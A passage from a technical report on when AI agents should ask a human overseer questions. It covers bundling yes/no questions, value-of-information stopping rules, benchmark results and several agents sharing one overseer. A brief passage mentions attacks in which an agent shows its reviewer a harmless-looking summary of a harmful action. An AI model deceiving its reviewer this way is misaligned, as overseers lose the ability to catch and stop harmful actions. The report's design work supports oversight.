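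If each of two guesses is right with probability *q*, combining them takes an average of 3 − *q* − *q*² questions. This is fewer than the two needed to ask separately only when *q* is above 0.618. *The Optimality of a Nested Generalized Pairwise Group Testing Procedure* (Malinovsky and Skorniakov, 2025) cites a 1960 proof by Ungar that below this value, asking about each point separately is best however many points there are. The paper also covers guesses with unequal chances. After a "no" to the combined question, the system should ask about the likelier guess first, because a "yes" to that one proves the other wrong. With chances of 0.95 and 0.6, this order takes an average of 1.48 questions and the reverse order takes 1.83. A guess too doubtful to combine with a similar one can therefore still be worth combining with a near-certain one.

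Bundling also works when refusals are likely. In the permissions example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, asking about one permission at a time took 2.09 questions on average. Suppose the robot first asks, "Would you refuse both 2 and 3?" The answer is "yes" 81% of the time, which closes both routes, so the robot can stop. Otherwise it asks about permission 1 and, if the overseer grants that, about permission 2, to find out which route is open. The average falls to 1 + 0.19 × (1 + 0.9) = 1.36 questions.

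### How large to make a bundle

The same problem arose earlier in medicine. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed screening US Army recruits for syphilis by mixing blood samples from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result would clear them all. Mathematicians call this group testing, and the mathematical results apply directly to questions that combine several guesses, with a wrong guess in place of an infected sample.

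If each point has a 0.9 chance of being right, six points are all right 53% of the time and seven points 48% of the time. A yes/no question about either bundle therefore yields almost one bit of information. After a "no", the system can find a wrong point by repeatedly halving the bundle. Suppose point 5 is the first wrong one among seven. The system asks whether points 1 to 3 are right ("yes"), then 4 and 5 ("no"), then 4 ("yes"), so point 5 must be wrong. Counting the original question, four questions have settled five points. Points 6 and 7 go back on the list, still with a 0.9 chance of being right, because point 5 is enough to explain the first "no".

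For a long list of equally likely points, this method gives the following sizes:

| Chance that each point is right | Best bundle | Chance of a "yes" | Questions per 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 60% | 100 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 49% | 89 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 51% | 73 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 48% | 47 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 49% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50% | 8 |

The best bundle size also depends on what the system does after a "no". *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (Malinovsky and Albert, 2016) compares several methods. When one point in ten is wrong, Dorfman's original method, which checks every point in a failed bundle, works best with bundles of four and takes 59.4 questions per 100 points. A later method checks the points in a failed bundle one by one until it finds a wrong one, then bundles the rest again. It works best with bundles of five and takes 52.3 questions. The best plan that always searches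 within the failed bundle takes 47.4, close to the lower limit of 46.9 set by entropy.

The exact bundle size matters little, since with halving, any size from five to eight points needs at most one more question per 100 points than the best size. Misjudging the probability that a point is wrong adds more questions. According to Malinovsky and Albert, a system that plans for 10% wrong points when the true figure is 20% needs 80.0 questions per 100 points instead of 72.9. If the true figure is 1%, it needs 18.0 instead of 8.3, still far fewer than the 100 needed to ask about each point separately.

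### Checking guessed labels in bundles

*Optimal and Efficient Binary Questioning for Accelerated Annotation* (Marchesoni-Acland, Morel and colleagues, 2025) applies bundling to data labelling, in which a person marks each item in a collection as positive or negative. A model estimates the probability of each label and predicts the labels of several items, and the person says whether all the predictions are right. In theory, Huffman's algorithm gives the best questions, but it has to consider every possible set of labels for the collection, and 20 items already have more than a million. Its questions would also be unusable, because the person would have to say whether the correct set of labels appears in a long list of sets.

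Four rules simplify the search:

1. The system considers guesses about one item, then two, then three, and stops as soon as a larger guess scores worse than the one before.
2. At each size, it considers only the likeliest guess, which consists of the labels it is surest of.
3. Each question contains a single guess, so the person only has to say whether it is right.
4. After a "no", the system repeats the guess without its least certain label. A "yes" then shows that the label it dropped was wrong. After another "no", it drops the next one.

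These rules give up some efficiency. If every label had a 0.9 chance of being right, the best bundle size under rule 4 would be four, which would take 52 questions per 100 labels instead of 47. Rule 4 works better when one label is clearly the most likely to be wrong.

The system chooses how many items to include in the next guess by looking a few questions ahead, exploring the most likely situations first. Where it stops, it scores the situation by either the remaining entropy or roughly the number of items still to label. In the experiments, it expanded up to eight situations per question and included at most eight items in a guess.

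On three kinds of artificial problem with ten items each, the method averaged 3.46, 6.31 and 5.20 questions, compared with 2.80, 6.11 and 5.08 for Huffman's plan. The larger tests used 6,000 images from each of four standard collections, reduced to two classes. For two collections the researchers trained the predictor beforehand. For the other two it started from scratch and learned from the answers. The table uses figures from the Marchesoni-Acland and colleagues preprint of 2023, for the version of the method that reached 2,500 labels soonest:

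| Images | Predictor at the start | Questions for the first 2,500 labels | End of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93% accurate | 348 | 6,000 labels after 2,185 questions |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR10) | 67% accurate | 1,932 | 3,050 labels after 2,500 questions |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | untrained | 699 | 4,978 labels after 2,500 questions |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | untrained | 626 | 4,733 labels after 2,500 questions |

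On the first 2,500 labels, the method saved 86% of the questions with the good predictor, 23% with the poor one, and 72% to 75% from scratch. These figures overstate the savings, because the system could pick the easy images first. Labelling all 6,000 house numbers saved only 64%. An AI system writing a report can't leave out the difficult points, so 64% is a better guide to what it would save.

The choice of score also mattered. One version measured progress by entropy and could ask about the most uncertain image on its own. With the poor predictor, it never bundled images and used 2,500 questions for 2,500 labels, because asking about a single image with even odds already provides a full bit, the most any yes/no question can provide. This version was also slower at first on the handwritten digits, but after 2,500 questions it had labelled 5,716 of them, more than the version in the table,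 probably because its early questions about hard images had improved the predictor more.

### Reading time

The answers in these tests came from the known labels, so nobody had to examine the data. Marchesoni-Acland and colleagues concede that counting answers makes sense only if each answer takes the same effort. They expect people to spot an odd image at a glance but to read pieces of text one by one, and they recommend checking this with experiments before building a tool.

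For the house numbers, the person would have had to look at each of the 2,500 images at least once. If looking at an image took as long as everything else in a question, the saving would drop from 86% to at most 43%. An overseer's points are usually text, so they are closer to the case with the smaller saving.

Suppose each question takes the overseer 10 seconds to turn to and answer, plus *t* seconds to read each point in it. In the two-point case, bundling takes an average of 12.9 + 2.29*t* seconds, and asking separately takes 20 + 2*t*. Bundling is faster as long as a point takes less than about 24 seconds to read. For a long list of points with a 0.9 chance of being right, the best size shrinks quickly as reading time grows:

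| Reading time per point | Best bundle | Average time per point, bundled | Time per point, asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 7 | 4.7 s | 10 s |
| 1 s | 5 | 6.3 s | 11 s |
| 5 s | 3 | 11.7 s | 15 s |
| 10 s | 2 | 17.8 s | 20 s |
| 25 s | 1 | 35 s | 35 s |

The calculation assumes that the overseer rereads a point whenever it comes up again, but much of this rereading is avoidable. An overseer who says "no" usually knows which point is wrong, whereas a blood test on mixed samples can't show which one is infected. If the overseer can click on the wrong point, the system needs no follow-up questions to find it, so somewhat larger bundles become worthwhile.

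A limit on how often agents may ask can also lead them to bundle questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as customer-service agents. Without a limit, 52.5% of the messages in which the agents chose to ask something contained more than one question. When an agent could send only one such message, the share rose to 64.1%. The bundled questions were mostly separate, so bundling reduced interruptions but the questions still needed several answers.

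The same researchers had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of these messages and judge which seemed more tiring. The word count of the agent's questions hardly predicted their judgments (57% agreement, against 50% for guessing). The value of the questions was a better predictor (74%). But the conversations in each pair were already similar in length, and the annotators only read them. Length may well matter more to someone who has to answer the questions.

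### Bundles that nobody reads

A tired overseer may approve a bundle without reading it. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that few users pay attention to or understand the list of permissions that appears when they install an app. Even people who do read may miss a mistake among correct details. In a pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, 21 people each reviewed one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and one that contradicted its source. Six noticed the broken requirement, and only one noticed the contradiction.

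Asking about everything separately is also risky. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of 290 reported problems involved actions that were approved automatically. Some of the affected users had turned off all prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session.

Bundling may also help the overseer stay alert, by making "no" a less rare answer. People who search images for targets present in 10% of images or fewer can miss 40% or more of those targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared targets that appeared in 10% and 50% of searches, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention. If each point has a 0.9 chance of being right, an overseer who checks points one at a time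 should say "no" about once in ten questions. With seven points per question, the overseer should say "no" about half the time. These studies didn't test whether the effect carries over from images to lists of text, and a longer list also gives the overseer more to skim.

How much unread approval matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the overseer approves 10% of single questions and 20% of two-point bundles without reading them, but reads carefully after saying "no". If each point has a 0.9 chance of being right, bundling two points saves an average of 0.77 questions compared with asking separately, but lets through an average of 0.02 more wrong points. Bundling is therefore worthwhile only if missing a mistake is less bad than asking the overseer about 38 more questions. That is easily true of a wrong page layout, but probably not of deleting the wrong folder.

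The system should therefore ask separately about deletions, payments and anything else that is hard to undo, even when it is sure of the answer, and bundle only minor points. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a related Microsoft proposal to send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a human reviewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts highlight important actions and show whether the user can reverse them. Within a bundle, the system can put the least certain point first, where a hurried overseer is most likely to see it.

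A bundled question should also list the points instead of summarising them. The Singapore Consensus describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks in which an agent shows its reviewer a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

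## Deciding when to stop asking and act

If the overseer would barely notice a wrong choice, the system should guess rather than ask, even when it could add the question to a bundle. It should ask when a wrong choice could do serious damage, even if it is nearly certain of the answer. Entropy can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure the stakes.

### The value of information

The value of information is how much better the system expects to act once it has an answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for agents based on language models:

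1. For each action, the system multiplies its worth under each candidate by that candidate's probability and adds up the results. The highest total is the value of acting now.
2. It imagines each possible answer, updates its belief, and finds the highest total again.
3. It averages these new totals, weighted by the chance of each answer.
4. It subtracts the value of acting now.

The system asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking. Otherwise it stops and acts. Suppose a question costs 0.2 and the overseer always answers correctly:

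| | Choosing a report format | Deleting old files |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 50/50 between two formats | 95% sure that the overseer wants them deleted |
| Worth of each outcome | right format 1, wrong format 0.9 | deletion 1 if wanted, −50 if not; leaving the files 0 |
| Value of acting now | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 | 0, by leaving the files (deleting averages 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55) |
| Value after an answer | 1 | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 |
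| Value of information | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Ask at a cost of 0.2? | no | yes |
| Answer uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |

A system that went by uncertainty would rank these questions the other way round.

If the system couldn't ask and was 95% sure that acting is right, it would leave the files alone, because acting beats doing nothing only above 98%. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) gives this threshold as C/(C + B), where C is the loss from a wrong action and B is the gain from a right one. Here it is 50/51.

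If the system's probability that the overseer wants the deletion is below 98%, it would do nothing without an answer, so an answer is worth that probability. Above 98%, it would delete without asking, so an answer is worth 50 times the probability that the overseer wants to keep the files. If asking counts as a loss of 0.2, the system should ask whenever its probability is between 20% and 99.6%. An answer about the format is never worth more than 0.05, so the system should never ask about it. No single certainty target, such as the 99% in the examples with wrong answers, suits both decisions.

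An answer is worth nothing if the system would do the same thing whatever the overseer said. Unreliable answers can be worthless for this reason. The overseer in the earlier example approves every good action and 80% of the bad ones, so a "yes" raises the probability that they want the deletion from 95% to only 96%. That is still below the 98% needed to delete the files, so the system would leave them alone after either answer. Reversing the question to "Should I keep the files?" makes it worth 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, which is slightly too little to justify asking.

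*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that if asking a question takes no time or effort, it can never make the result worse on average, because the system can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes that the system updates its belief correctly and still has the same actions available afterwards. The paper also shows that expected information gain is a special case of the value of information, where the only reward is the logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the true candidate.

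### When one answer is not enough

The calculation above assumes that the system will act straight after the next answer, which can make the system stop asking too early. Suppose an agent could send the quarterly report to a client, but needs the overseer's permission both to share the figures and to contact the client. The overseer would grant each permission with probability 0.8, independently of the other. Sending the report is worth 1 if the overseer would grant both and −10 otherwise, and not sending it is worth 0.

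Sending it now would average 0.64 × 1 − 0.36 × 10 = −2.96, so the agent wouldn't send it. After a "yes" about the figures, sending would still average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. The agent would hold back after either answer, so the question on its own is worth nothing, and the same goes for the question about the client. Asking both is another matter:

| Plan | Value | Average cost of asking | Net |
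|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask about the figures, then act | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Ask about the figures and, after a "yes", about the client | 0.64 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.28 |

A system that looks one question ahead never gets to the last row.

The robot in the permissions example has the same problem. No single answer can open a route, so if the robot looked only one question ahead, it would give up at once, however valuable reaching the switch was. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the best plan takes 2.09 questions on average and finds a route 17.1% of the time. With a penalty of 0.2 per question, the average total penalty is 0.42, so asking is worthwhile only if reaching the switch is worth more than 0.42/0.171, or about 2.4.

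Heckerman and colleagues point out that the one-question method contradicts itself, because it assumes the system will act after the next answer but then lets the system ask again. As a partial remedy, they suggest that the system ask the best single question if any is worth more than it costs. If none is, the system ranks the questions by value minus cost and checks the top two together, then the top three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth more than its total cost, the system asks the first question in it, then starts again. In the report example, the pair is worth 0.64 and costs at most 0.4, so the agent asks.

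The method can still miss a useful pair of questions. Irrelevant questions also have zero value, so they can fall between the two and add to the group's burden on the overseer. Removing irrelevant questions first, as in the search for relevant permissions, makes this less likely.

Repeating a question can work in the same way when answers are unreliable. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) gives the example of choosing between an item of known value and one that the system can measure only roughly. A single measurement isn't worth making, so a system that considers only the next measurement stops immediately. Several measurements in a row would be worthwhile, and each one up to the third adds more value than the one before.

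No quick method solves the problem in general. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, note that greedy selection has no performance guarantee here. They prove that even computing the value of a set of observations is intractable in some simple probability models, but they give efficient exact methods for unknowns that form a chain, such as one sensor's temperature readings over a day. Still, looking one question ahead is often good enough in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which looking only one question ahead did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease.

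### Tests with language models

Dong and colleagues compared the value-of-information rule with simpler stopping rules, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. There were four tasks:

- identifying one of 100 animals, worth 1 if correct;
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real patient conversations, worth 10 if correct;
- predicting which of three flights a traveller would choose, after seeing five earlier choices;
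- buying a product in an online shop from a request with details removed.

The animal and disease tasks formed one mixed game. The rival systems never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when they knew enough, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers tried several thresholds and numbers of questions and kept the best for each cost. This table gives the scores for Gemini in the mixed game:

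| Cost per question | Best rival | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask 5 questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The rule did best at low question penalties without any tuning, but did worse than a tuned threshold at 0.10 and worse than never asking at 0.20. With correct probabilities, it could not have done worse on average than never asking, because it allows a question only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. The model's estimates of its questions' value must therefore have been too high. Dong and colleagues found the model's probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals. Picking the highest of several rough estimates also favours the ones that are too high, which probably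 made the overestimation worse.

Dong and colleagues report that the rule matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, but some of the margins are uncertain. For the same model and game, an appendix table gives the lead as 0.26 points instead of 1.36 when the cost is 0.05. At that cost in the online shop, GPT-4.1 scored 0.52 with the rule and 0.54 without asking anything. The rule also didn't always respond much to the cost. When the cost rose from 0.01 to 0.05, GPT-4.1 went from 11.8 questions per animal game to 11.5, while Gemini went from 8.5 to 4.2.

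A pair of games shows the benefit of taking the stakes into account. With a confidence threshold of 90%, the system stopped after nine questions about a patient and gave the wrong diagnosis. With the value-of-information rule, it asked thirteen questions and got the diagnosis right. In the animal game, the system guessed correctly after eight questions using the value-of-information rule, but asked seventeen using the threshold.

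The rule needs no threshold, but someone still has to set the value of each outcome and the penalty for asking a question. The penalty should be higher when the overseer is busy, for instance because other agents are waiting. Dong and colleagues used the same penalty for every question and simulated the users, so their results don't show what penalty suits a real person.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues isolated the effect of using value of information rather than information gain by testing both inside one system, REVOIR. A language model answered ambiguous questions after clarifying them with a simulated user, and another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the version based on value of information reached its best grade of 0.55 after 5.6 questions. The version based on information gain kept asking after its answers had stopped improving, up to about nine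 questions, and its grade stayed below 0.54. Asking made only a modest difference to the grades under any method. Even a model that reworded the correct answer scored just 0.62.

In a second test, an agent cooked meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. Without the examples, it did about as well as an agent that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions.

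A system can also learn when to stop asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses shopping conversations in which "that jacket" could mean several items. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and each question subtracted 0.1. Guessing between two jackets averages 0, while asking one question that separates them and then answering correctly scores 0.9. In the paper's method, a language model drafts both a question and an answer, and a small trained component picks the one it predicts will score higher. This method chose the best number of questions more consistently than two standard methods that train the whole model.

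### Whether agents find the facts that matter

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) tested whether agents ask about facts that would change their plans. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, while a person or a simulated operator knows the missing facts. A solver, a program that computes the best plan exactly, measures how much each fact matters.

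To measure regret, the solver looks for the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, given that the fact may or may not hold. That loss is the regret, which ranges from 0 for an optimal plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. If the regret is zero, the same plan is best in both cases, so there is no need to ask. Unlike the value of information, regret can be calculated without probabilities.

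In one task, two vehicles take people to appointments. The best plan changes if vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, but not if vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. Tang and colleagues call the second fact a twin, meaning that it resembles an important fact but doesn't affect the best plan. An agent that can recognise which facts matter should ask about them much more often than about their twins.

The same task contains a real case of the two-permission problem. The regret for a 25-minute limit on each ride is zero if the agent knows only the records, but rises to 0.141 once it knows the other missing facts. For the return time of vehicle 1, regret falls from 0.353 to 0.007.

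Four models took the test, with a simulated operator:

| Model | Questions per task | Important facts it asked about | Twins it asked about | First plans that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 39% | 27% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 36% | 29% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 36% | 31% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 2% | 0% | 98% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so their main weakness was finding out what they needed to know. Asking more questions didn't solve this. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on average, but its questions covered 24% of the important facts and 21% of the twins, which is hardly better than choosing at random.

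The test is stricter than most real conversations because the operator answers only questions about specific objects, so "Are there any other constraints?" gets no useful reply. A helpful overseer might well answer that question fully, though a busy one might miss some constraints.

Tang and colleagues suggested using the solver to rank questions by regret but did not test this. An agent could do something similar by adding each possible fact to its plan in turn and asking only about those that change the result, much like the search for relevant permissions. It would also have to try some facts together to catch ones like the ride limit.

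### When people ask

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how people decide between asking and acting. In the first, 125 participants chose replies in situations such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list everything, list only the kind of drink the customer probably wanted, or ask what the customer was looking for. Participants chose to ask most often when the list was long and the customer's taste was unclear. When the list was short, they preferred to list everything.

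Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, here the average loss from acting now instead of with full knowledge. It equals the value of information for an answer that removes all doubt. In their model, the chance of asking rises smoothly with expected regret:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−τ(regret − c)</sup>),

where τ sets how sharply it rises and *c* is the regret at which people are equally likely to ask or act. The best estimates were 3.6 for τ and 0.18 for *c*. With these values, the model predicts a question about 62% of the time for a long list and an unclear taste, 49% for a long list and a fairly clear taste, and 44% for a short list.

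In the second experiment, 120 people read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask or act. With two cabinets instead of one, the rating for asking which cabinet rose by about 20 points, and a third cabinet made no further difference. When the possible mistakes were more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating for asking rose by only about 4.5 points.

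The stakes should have mattered much more under the value-of-information rule. People's habits are therefore a poor model for an agent that can do irreversible damage. However, the experiments used imaginary situations and did not vary how burdensome it was to ask, so they don't show how people would treat a busy overseer.

### Acting first, and asking too late

If the overseer can easily correct a mistake, acting can be better than asking. Suppose the system is choosing between two equally likely types of chart, worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A question subtracts 0.2 from that value, and a correction subtracts 0.3 because the overseer has to look at the wrong chart first. Asking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Acting is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 on average, since the overseer has to correct the chart only half the time. If the chart goes straight to a client and nobody can correct it, acting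 is worth only 0.5 on average, so the system should ask.

REVOIR makes this comparison by simulating the user's corrections as well as their answers. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections in the test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR at its best used a total of 3.6 questions and corrections. The version based on information gain used 6.9 and got a slightly better grade (0.58 against 0.57). A system that asked until its entropy was low enough used as many as 12.

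Corrections from real people may be less helpful than simulated ones. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. After a wrong plan, 43% of these people's replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. People also have to notice a mistake before they can correct it, and many participants in a study by Zheng and colleagues failed to notice.

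A long task is harder to correct because the system builds on its early choices. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how quickly answers lose their value. The researchers removed a detail from each task and supplied it after the agent had done a set share of the work. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks with software tools:

| Missing detail | Never supplied | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Known from the start |
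|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the result should be | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

An answer about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a task. An answer about the data that arrived 90% of the way through was worse than no answer. This is consistent with the proof that free information never hurts on average, because by then the agent no longer had the same choices as at the start.

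When the models chose for themselves when to ask, they asked too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A system deciding whether to delay a question should consider how much less useful the answer will be later. It should usually ask questions about the goal before starting work.

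### When a safe plan is already known

Sometimes the system already has a permitted plan, and further permissions would only improve it. Zhang and colleagues studied this case in their 2018 work on side effects. In their setup, a robot knows a safe route and may interrupt the overseer once, with a message that asks about a limited number of features, such as carpets and boxes. The robot has no probabilities for the answers, so it can't calculate the value of information and instead chooses the message with the smallest maximum regret.

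The regret of a message is the time the robot loses because it asked about these features instead of others. To find the maximum, the robot imagines an adversary who decides what the overseer would allow and which message would have been better. Suppose it may ask about two features, and these are its routes:

- The safe route takes 10 minutes.
- Crossing the carpet takes 5 minutes.
- Crossing the carpet and pushing box 1 takes 4 minutes.
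- Pushing box 2 takes 5 minutes.

| The robot asks about | Worst case | Time taken | Time after the best message | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and box 1 | The overseer allows only box 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 minutes |
| Carpet and box 2 | The overseer allows only the carpet and box 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 minute |
| Box 1 and box 2 | The overseer allows only the carpet and box 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 minutes |

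The robot should ask about the carpet and box 2. A greedy method called Chain of Adversaries starts with the fastest route and adds the permissions that route needs. It would ask about the carpet and box 1, and then could not ask about box 2.

This caution can make the average journey longer when the robot knows something about what the overseer is likely to permit. If the chances of permission are 0.9 for the carpet, 0.9 for box 1 and 0.1 for box 2, the journey averages 4.7 minutes when the robot asks about the carpet and box 1, and 5.5 minutes with the minimax-regret choice. Minimax regret makes most sense when the robot has no probabilities it can trust.

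Checking every message soon takes too long, so Zhang and colleagues start with a few features and add only those that the adversary's best routes would use. They also skip any message that an earlier result shows can't be better. They tested this on 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets and an always-available safe path. The greedy method did nearly as well when the message could cover only one or two carpets. It did worse with larger messages, most clearly when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. Once a message could cover nearly all the carpets, the choice hardly mattered.

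A poor choice of message can't make the robot unsafe, because the robot treats every unanswered point as a refusal. At worst, the robot wastes the overseer's time and takes the slow route. It can limit that waste without knowing any probabilities. In the example, no answer can save more than 6 minutes, so if saving 6 minutes of the robot's time doesn't justify interrupting the overseer, the robot should take the safe route without asking.

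## Several AI agents sharing one overseer

So far, this report has assumed that each overseer works with one system. When several agents share an overseer, answering one delays answers to the others. Whether an agent should ask now and which question the overseer should answer first therefore depend on all the questions waiting.

Queues of this kind are already common. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run three or more agents at once at some point each week. At Anthropic, agents worked six times as many hours as employees in August 2026, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calls human attention the bottleneck. Agents there spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one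 asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), though some of that time probably comes from sessions that people left open while doing something else.

### The model

Wang and colleagues give each agent one task with one missing fact. For example, a purchasing agent has to choose a supplier but doesn't know the longest delivery time the overseer will accept. The limit may be in earlier orders. The agent also has independent work, which doesn't depend on the missing fact, such as calculating each supplier's total price. The task is finished when the agent has the fact and has completed the independent work.

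Time is divided into periods. In each one:

1. A central controller decides whether to add a new question to the overseer's queue.
2. The overseer turns out to be available or not. The chance of being available is *a* in every period. An available overseer answers at most one question.
3. Each agent searches the records once, does one unit of independent work, or waits. It can do any of these while its question is in the queue.
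4. If a search succeeds, the controller withdraws that agent's question.

Four costs count against the system:

| Cost | Symbol | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | *w* | every period in which a task is unfinished; higher for urgent tasks |
| Search | *c* | every search |
| Interruption | κ | every question sent, withdrawn or not |
| Answer | η | every question the overseer answers |

The aim is to minimize the expected total. Each agent must get its missing fact before it can finish, so the model covers only where and when to get that fact, not whether it is worth getting.

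### When a single agent should stop searching

Let *p* be the chance that the records contain the fact, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup> / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup>].

The denominator is the chance that the first *k* searches all fail, either because the fact isn't there or because they missed it. With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chances fall quickly:

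| Failed searches so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fact is in the records | 60% | 43% | 27% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| Chance that the next search finds it | 30% | 21% | 14% | 8% | 4% | 2% |

Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy for an agent that has finished its other work has two thresholds: the number of failures after which it asks, and the number after which it stops searching while its question waits.

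The second threshold comes from a short comparison. A successful search saves the overseer's answer, worth η, and an average wait of 1/*a* periods at a cost of *w* each. While the overseer is away, the agent should therefore search again if

q(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for delay, 1 for an answer and 0.1 for a search, and the overseer is available half the time. The term in brackets then equals 3, and a search is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%, so the agent stops searching after five failures.

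The threshold for asking also depends on the penalty for interrupting the overseer, because an agent that hasn't asked yet can still avoid interrupting. In this example, the agent asks immediately if the penalty is 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. At 60, the agent searches longer than it would with a question already in the queue, because one more successful search could spare the overseer the interruption.

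### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

An agent with plenty of other work might seem to be in less of a hurry to ask. It can be the other way round. Keep the same costs, set the interruption cost at 1, and suppose that there is an even chance that the records contain the fact and that one search is enough to settle it. These are the expected total costs:

| Independent work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, keep searching | Ask first, stop searching |
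|---|---|---|---|
| None | **3.10** | 3.30 | 4.00 |
| One unit | 3.60 | **3.55** | 4.00 |

The 3.55 includes 1 for the interruption and 1 for the first period of delay. Half the time, the overseer is available and answers while the agent does its last unit of work, which adds 1 and finishes the task. Otherwise the agent searches, which adds 0.1. If it finds the fact, it withdraws the question and works for one more period, which adds 1. If it doesn't, it works while it waits for the overseer, which adds 3 on average. The total is 1 + 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 3.55.

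An agent can keep working while it waits for the overseer's answer, but not while it searches the records. If it has no other work to do, it loses no working time by checking the records first.

The last column shows why it matters that the agent can withdraw a question. If asking meant giving up the search, the agent would search first, because that has the lower figure (3.60, compared with 4.00 for asking first). Withdrawing a question that no longer matters also frees the overseer's time for another agent.

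Asking first isn't obviously better for the overseer, though. It raises the chance that the overseer has to answer from 50% with searching first to 75%. It saves the agent 0.80 in delay and searching but adds 0.75 to the overseer's burden. If an interruption were weighted at more than 1.1 instead of 1, searching first would be better overall. Much depends on how the designer weighs the overseer's time against a late report.

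When agents in the model could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the single-agent settings that Wang and colleagues examined. Letting agents withdraw questions lowered the total cost in all of those settings, by an average of 1.9% to 6.6%, but it also increased the number of answers from the overseer in 19% to 40% of them. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor guide to how well it uses the overseer's attention.

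### Why no separate score always works

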